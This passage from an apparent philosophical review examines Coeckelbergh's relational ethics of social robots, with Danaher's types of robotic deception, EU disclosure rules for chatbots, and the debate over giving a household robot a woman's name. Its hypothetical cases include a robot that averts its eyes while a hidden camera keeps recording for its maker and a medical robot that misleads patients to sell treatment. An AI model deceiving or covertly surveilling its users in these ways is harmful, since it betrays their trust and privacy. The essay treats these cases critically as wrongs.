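Coeckelbergh ends the paper with the politics of deception. He quotes the philosopher Vilém Flusser, who traced the word "machine" to a Greek word for a device that deceives, such as the Trojan Horse. Flusser wrote that even a lever cheats gravity. If all design involves some trickery, there is little point in forbidding it, so Coeckelbergh asks who has the power to deceive. He answers that deceit is a problem only when that power belongs to one person or group. He accepts deceit that everyone has the power to practise, as long as the performance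 also meets ethical criteria, and he hopes that we can all become as cunning as Ulysses.

This explains some of the unease about companion chatbots. Ayrin has a little of the power, because she wrote Leo's character, but the company has far more. Sharing the power would not always help, though. Software that lets anyone imitate a relative's voice on the phone gives many people the power to deceive, and a grandmother who sends money to a false grandson is no better off for it. Coeckelbergh can say that his ethical criteria rule this out, but then the fraud is wrong because it fails those criteria, so concentrated power is not the only problem with deceit.

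Danaher's account of robotic deception provides a harder test. He calls it superficial state deception when a robot displays feelings it lacks, and hidden state deception when it conceals its abilities. A third kind, external state deception, concerns the outside world, as when a medical robot misleads you about your health to sell you treatment.

Like Coeckelbergh, Danaher does not count most superficial displays as deception, but his reason is different. He argues that we cannot look directly into another person's mind, so behaviour is our best evidence of what others feel. If a robot consistently behaves in every way as if it cares for someone, he thinks she is justified in treating the care as genuine. He calls this ethical behaviourism and presents it as a view about evidence, not about what feelings are. It gives him a clearer idea than Coeckelbergh has of how a robot can fail. A robot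 that professes affection but acts against its user's interests may be a false friend, even if she never notices.

Margot Kaminski and colleagues devised the example of the robot with the hidden camera. When its owner starts to undress, the robot turns its eyes away. She takes this to mean that it isn't watching, as she would with a person, but the camera keeps recording for the company that made the robot. Danaher calls this a betrayal if the robot has become a companion to her. He follows the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who says that betrayal typically involves a third party. The company takes advantage of the trust that the robot's friendly behaviour has built up.

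Coeckelbergh's vocabulary can describe much of this. The robot performs tact for its owner while recording her for the company. She takes part in the performance but has no say in the recording, and the company holds nearly all the power. But to explain why this wrongs her, we have to add that she mistakenly thinks nobody is watching. Whether she is mistaken depends on a fact about the robot, and Coeckelbergh advises us to look at the relation instead. His idea of success doesn't explain the wrong either, because the performance succeeds completely until she finds the camera. He could point to bad consequences, but the company seems to have wronged her even if she never finds out and nobody ever looks at the recording.

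The same would be true if Tom's assistant kept listening after its light went off. Coeckelbergh says the word "deception" may be worth keeping if people free it from its metaphysical burdens, and calling a hidden camera deceptive requires very few metaphysical assumptions.

### Telling users that it is a machine

Part of the ethics of honesty is now law in the European Union. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026 according to the European Commission, requires providers to design AI systems so that people are explicitly told when they are dealing with one directly. As Fadilpašić (2026) points out in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*, the EU has put penalties for high-risk AI on hold, but not these rules. When the European Commission (2026) published guidelines on them in July, it said they would reduce the risk of "deception and manipulation".

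Besides chatbots on a screen, the rule covers voice assistants, humanoid robots and companion devices, which the law firm Stephenson Harwood lists among the guidelines' examples. The firm says that users must have the information no later than their first interaction. According to heise online's *AI Transparency*, the draft guidelines let providers choose how to inform people, but with a condition about children and other particularly vulnerable groups. This partly addresses the Sharkeys' concern about audiences who don't know that they are watching a show.

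The notice changes little for Tom and Ayrin, because they already know. A chatbot can also announce on Monday that it is an AI and then say on Wednesday, in an example from Voinea and colleagues, "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday." Character.AI, which offers chatbot characters, comes closer to Tognazzini's standard by warning users that everything the characters say is made up. But even a user who remembers the warning may feel that she has let someone down, and may write more often. Coeckelbergh's approach does better here than the ethics of honesty, because we can use it to ask whether it is good for her to play the part of a neglectful friend, even if the company has been honest with her throughout.

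Teo and colleagues consider disclosure necessary but not sufficient. They argue that it relies on users acting rationally on the facts, whereas people bond with chatbots they know are machines. The children who met Cog did much the same. Teo and colleagues also mention soldiers who held funerals for bomb-disposal robots, which nobody would mistake for people.

These cases show that people can stay attached despite knowing what they are talking to, but not how strong their attachment would have been without that knowledge. Someone could test this by giving regular reminders to some new users of a companion chatbot and none to others, then comparing the two groups after several months. The timing of the reminders may also matter. A study by Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, which Teo and colleagues cite, found that people had formed emotional connections with chatbots over time without seeking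 companionship. A notice in the first conversation reaches such people before they become attached.

Voinea and colleagues want companies to repeatedly draw users out of the fiction during use. They propose cues at key moments, a record of how much time someone has spent chatting, and limits on the memory and personalisation that make a chatbot feel intimate. If a chatbot keeps causing grave harm despite these measures, they think the company may have to withdraw it.

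## A household robot with a woman's name: the 2022 account of anthropomorphism

Suppose a family buys a household robot that clears the table, folds the laundry and answers in a soft voice, and they name it Emma. Nobody in the family thinks that Emma is a woman or that it minds doing the laundry, so there is little deception to criticize. In *Three Responses to Anthropomorphism in Social Robotics*, Coeckelbergh uses a similar example to show that the name may still be a problem. He argues that people who give a female name to a robot that serves them repeat, and help to spread, a culture that expects women to serve.

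On Coeckelbergh's account, the name helps make the robot a companion with a gender. Emma is still a tool, and the family may see it as one whenever it needs charging. But they will also talk to it in the ways their community finds normal for someone called Emma. The designers contributed to this by giving the robot a soft voice, which encouraged such a name. Coeckelbergh therefore discusses both users' anthropomorphism and what he calls anthropomorphization, the work designers do to give a robot human characteristics.

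### Mere tools or welcome others

Coeckelbergh develops his own view against two others. The first, which he calls naïve instrumentalism, holds that robots are mere tools and that someone who treats Emma as a person is making a psychological mistake. An instrumentalist may find this mistake useful. If a soft voice helps the family use the robot well, the designer can exploit their bias, like the magician in the 2018 paper. Another instrumentalist may want designers to stop encouraging the mistake because it misleads people. Coeckelbergh points out that this could end social robotics, since it is unclear how a robot with no human-like features could interact socially with anyone.

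His example of the stricter attitude is the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, who argues in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that people own robots, choose their goals and are responsible for what they do. She used "slaves" to mean "servants you own", and she thought servants were a good thing as long as nobody was dehumanised. She worries that people will waste their limited time and attention for relationships on machines, and that institutions will blame machines for decisions people made. She therefore argues that builders should avoid a human shape where they can, let owners see the robot's program as well as its friendly interface, and back up its memory so that nobody hesitates between saving a robot and saving a person from a fire. She would not object to the name Emma, because she has no wish to stop people naming or petting their robots as long as most people understand that robots are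 machines.

Uncritical posthumanists, who hold the second view, welcome robots as "others" and forget that people make them and profit from them. Posthumanists deny that humans are the centre of the world. Coeckelbergh mentions Donna Haraway and Bruno Latour, who question the boundary between people and machines. Someone inspired by them might welcome Emma as a member of the household. But a posthumanist might also object that the family is treating the robot as a human being, and so projecting their self-image onto it, when they should respect it as something different.

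Coeckelbergh bases this objection on a reading of the philosopher David Gunkel. Gunkel draws on Emmanuel Levinas, who thought that ethics begins when another person calls on us to respond. Gunkel asks whether a robot could be an other in this sense. Puzio (2024) explains in *Not Relational Enough?* that, for Gunkel, people respond to others before ascribing properties such as consciousness to them. Gunkel also argues that philosophers have no agreed definition of consciousness and no sure way to detect it.

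Coeckelbergh admits that his two opponents may look like straw men, though he thinks some researchers hold milder versions of these views. He adds that Gunkel's own position is more critical than the one it might lead to. "Naïve" is also a poor description of Bryson, because Coeckelbergh uses the word for people who overlook what tools do besides serving a purpose, and much of Bryson's chapter is about that. For example, she describes an unstaffed railway station where a train fails to stop at six on a Sunday morning and nobody is there to apologise or call a taxi. She also chose the word "slave" because she hoped it would change how the public thought about robots.

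Bryson misjudged the word "slave" itself. In *clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) wrote that she no longer used the line in talks, because nobody can say "slave" without invoking its human history. This is close to Coeckelbergh's point about female names. She later updated the post to respond to an article on why people give robots female names, and agreed with the writer Laurie Penny that AI ethics is a feminist issue.

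### Instruments-in-relation

Coeckelbergh rejects an assumption he thinks these views share, that humans and robots first exist separately and then enter into a relation. He considers the relation internal, meaning roughly that nobody can understand a robot apart from the people who make it, use it and talk about it. He does not seek a compromise between the two views because he finds it unclear what it would mean for a robot to be partly a tool and partly an other.

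Robots serve human goals, but they also change them. In one of Coeckelbergh's examples, designers give a robot human-like features so that it can communicate with patients. Communicating with patients used to mean one person talking with another, but now a machine can do it, so the hospital has reached its goal partly by changing what the goal means. A family that lets Emma read the bedtime story may change what bedtime stories mean in the same way.

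Coeckelbergh uses the term epistemological anthropocentrism for the idea that whatever we know or say about a robot depends on human experience, language and ways of making sense of things. This is a claim about knowledge and leaves open whether only humans matter morally. What counts as a robot also depends partly on how people talk. Most technical definitions would include a self-driving car, for example, but people generally call it a car. He concludes that what a robot "is" depends on what we say about it and how we respond to it. This is plausible for whether it is a servant or a companion, but much less so for whether it has a microphone. If the family renamed the robot Frank, they might treat it differently, but the robot would record just as much of what they said.

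The meaning of a robot also depends on the wider culture. Coeckelbergh borrows the term "form of life" from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein and uses it for the shared practices that give words and things their meaning. If Emma tells a joke, only people who share enough of its background will laugh. Robots in turn affect how people understand the world. A robot servant may convey that society consists of masters and servants, and a child who gives Emma orders all day could learn this without being taught. Nobody fully controls such meanings, since users may find a gesture hostile even if the designers meant it to be friendly.

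Coeckelbergh therefore calls robots "instruments-in-relation". They are tools, but always connected to people and to the culture in which people use them.

### Who profits from Emma

Coeckelbergh thinks all these relations involve power. Companies can use social robots to collect and sell data, replace workers, or persuade owners to buy things, while taking no visible part in the conversation. The people who make the robots may work under exploitative conditions. Someone who celebrates Emma as an "other" may overlook all this, while those who call it a mere tool may not see power as a question about technology. Coeckelbergh draws on Karl Marx and on Michel Foucault, who found power in everyday relations as well as in governments.

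Unlike the deception objection, this covers harm to people who have no false beliefs about the robot. The family could understand exactly how Emma works and still raise a son who expects women to tidy up after him.

However, Coeckelbergh also writes that the robot's "anthropomorphic mask" hides human power. A mask conceals a real face, so the metaphor brings back the division between appearance and reality that he has opposed since 2012. He needs some such division here, as with the hidden camera, because the family can be mistaken about where Emma sends their conversations.

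### Why a robot cannot be a friend

In a footnote, Coeckelbergh says that robots are not others in the sense of friends or companions. He writes that we value friends partly because we did not create them, and that we cannot create their otherness, though a degree of it can emerge as people interact with a robot. He does not develop the point.

This sounds like the kind of argument Coeckelbergh usually distrusts. In 2012 he asked why the artificial origin of a robot's emotions should matter if the exchange went well, but in 2022 he treats an artificial origin as enough to rule out friendship. His argument also resembles Bryson's that people determine everything a robot wants. Coeckelbergh could reply that being made by someone is a relation, not an inner property like consciousness. But parents create their children, in one sense, and can become friends with them when they grow up.

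A better version of the argument would say that a friend must be independent. Friends can refuse a request or lose interest in us, and their affection is worth more because they could have withheld it. Emma's manufacturer decides how Emma responds to the family and can change this with an update. That is a good reason to doubt that Emma is a friend, and it fits what Coeckelbergh says about power. But this argument depends on how the robot works and who controls it, so his readers would have to look behind the performance after all. It also leaves open whether a more independent robot could be a friend, which the footnote seems to rule out.

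### Whether the account is too human

Some critics think relational approaches are still too centred on humans. Puzio makes this objection to Coeckelbergh's earlier work and to Gunkel's. She says both let people treat robots as if they had certain properties, but still take those properties from humans. They also picture relationships as being between separate individuals. Puzio wants to start from what people and machines do together. In robot-assisted surgery, for example, the surgeon and the robot adapt to each other, and she calls the operation a "co-action" that neither could perform alone. Similarly, she could say that Emma and the family clean the kitchen together, because the family has learned to leave the chairs where Emma can get round them.

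The 2022 paper answers part of this objection by denying that humans and robots are separate to begin with. Coeckelbergh could add that people can describe even a co-action only in human terms. He also has a practical reason to keep the focus on people, since somebody has to be responsible for what Emma does with the family's data. Puzio sees this difficulty in her own approach. She asks how anyone could be responsible if people existed only through their relations, and accepts that ethics cannot rest on relationships alone.

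Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, makes three objections to the idea that robots have moral standing because of how people relate to them. The first is that this idea still puts humans at the centre, although its supporters claim to have moved beyond that, because it makes a robot's standing depend on how people see it, whatever goes on inside the robot. This is more of a problem for Gunkel than for Coeckelbergh. According to *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, Gunkel bases moral status on the encounter with the robot itself, whereas Coeckelbergh gives robots standing only indirectly, through their value to humans. Coeckelbergh's 2022 paper also sets moral status aside and openly calls its theory of knowledge anthropocentric. Sætra says that anthropocentrism is not necessarily bad, and suggests that relational thinkers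 defend a weak form of it.

His second objection is that a robot's properties still matter, because how we relate to something depends on what it is like. The family might never have chosen the name Emma for a robot with a gruff voice. Coeckelbergh can agree, because he says a robot's appearance helps shape its meaning. He denies only that its features determine that meaning by themselves.

The third objection is harder to answer. People also form attachments to objects such as a security blanket, or the volleyball in the film *Cast Away*, and Sætra asks who decides which of these relations count. The 2022 paper does not give anything moral standing, so it does not have to settle which objects deserve it, but it still has to address who decides which meanings count. Suppose the parents say that Emma is just a name, while an aunt finds it insulting to women. Coeckelbergh would tell them to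 consider the wider culture, but people in that culture disagree as well. He concedes that his approach cannot decide for or against a particular case of anthropomorphism, and can only help people see what they need to discuss.

### What a name does

Coeckelbergh claims that the female name both reflects a culture and spreads it. The first claim is easy to believe. The second is causal, and he offers no evidence for it, though he does cite Kate Darling's research on how names and backstories affect people's responses to robots.

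In an experiment behind that research, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal asked 101 people to hit a small, insect-like toy robot with a mallet (*Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, 2015). Beforehand, some read that the robot was called Frank, was friendly and liked the colour red. Others read about a nameless "object" that had got out of the building and had behaved oddly ever since, and the rest read nothing.

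People waited an average of 5.44 seconds before hitting Frank and 6.06 seconds before hitting the nameless robot with a past, compared with 3.53 seconds when there was no story. The effect of each story was only just statistically significant, and the two stories did not differ significantly from each other. Darling and colleagues found a clear effect only for robots that had not been moving, which people hit after 6.45 seconds with a story and 2.58 without one. For moving robots the figures were 5.05 and 4.44, a difference that could easily be chance. People who scored high on a test of concern for others also waited longer, which suggests that they felt some empathy and weren't just worried about breaking the robot.

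Darling (2015), in *'Who's Johnny?'*, concludes that the way people introduce a robot can change how others treat it. She thinks encouraging anthropomorphism is sometimes desirable and sometimes not, and that word choice could help separate these cases. The experiment supports Coeckelbergh's general point about language. It shows less about names, because no participant met a robot with a name but no story, and the nameless robot did at least as well as Frank. It also didn't compare women's names with men's. Researchers could test Coeckelbergh's claim by giving families identical robots with female names, male names or no names, and asking the children some months later who should do which chores.

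### What a designer could do with this

Coeckelbergh ends by saying that we need "more anthropomorphizing rather than less". He stretches the usual meaning of the word, since he mainly wants people to recognise that all robots are human products, full of human purposes and meanings, rather than to build more robots like Emma. A family that took his advice might think less about Emma's moods and more about the people who chose its voice. He still thinks that human-like design can be very problematic and needs scrutiny.

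Coeckelbergh does not say whether anyone should build such robots. He writes that some readers may conclude it is safer not to, and that those who go ahead must take the cultural meanings and consequences into account. He says designers should try to imagine what their robots could come to mean, including unintended meanings, and that researchers in the humanities and social sciences could help by developing scenarios. He wants engineering students to learn such methods. He also gives users some of the responsibility, as citizens who should understand that robots are part of their society.

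Emma's designer would learn from this that choosing a voice is not a purely technical decision. She could try several voices with families and listen to how they talk to the robot. But she would not learn which voice to choose. She could leave the name to the family, in line with Coeckelbergh's 2018 advice to keep designs open, but most families might still pick a woman's name. He admits it is hard to say how far designers are responsible for meanings they did not expect. Bryson's advice to avoid a human shape is easier to follow but would not solve this problem, because people name even robot vacuum cleaners.

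Research on chatbots offers her little more. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*, surveyed work on conversational agents based on large language models. Of the 910 records they found, 22 met their criteria, and only six were empirical studies. Many authors recommended measures such as telling users that they are talking to an AI, but did not specify how such notices should work over time or what measured effect should lead a company to redesign its product. The reviewers found no tests of ways to make the agents seem less human. The studies dealt mostly with harm to individuals and much less with effects on society, such as the one Coeckelbergh fears from female names.

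Ferrario and colleagues conclude from this literature that simple human-like features may be acceptable if they only make a system easier to use. They see serious problems beginning when the system takes on a role, such as friend or therapist, that creates expectations it cannot meet. If Coeckelbergh is right about Emma, a name can bring such a role with it, even though it looks like a simple feature. The reviewers call for long-term studies that connect particular human-like features with measurable effects, and those effects with design decisions.
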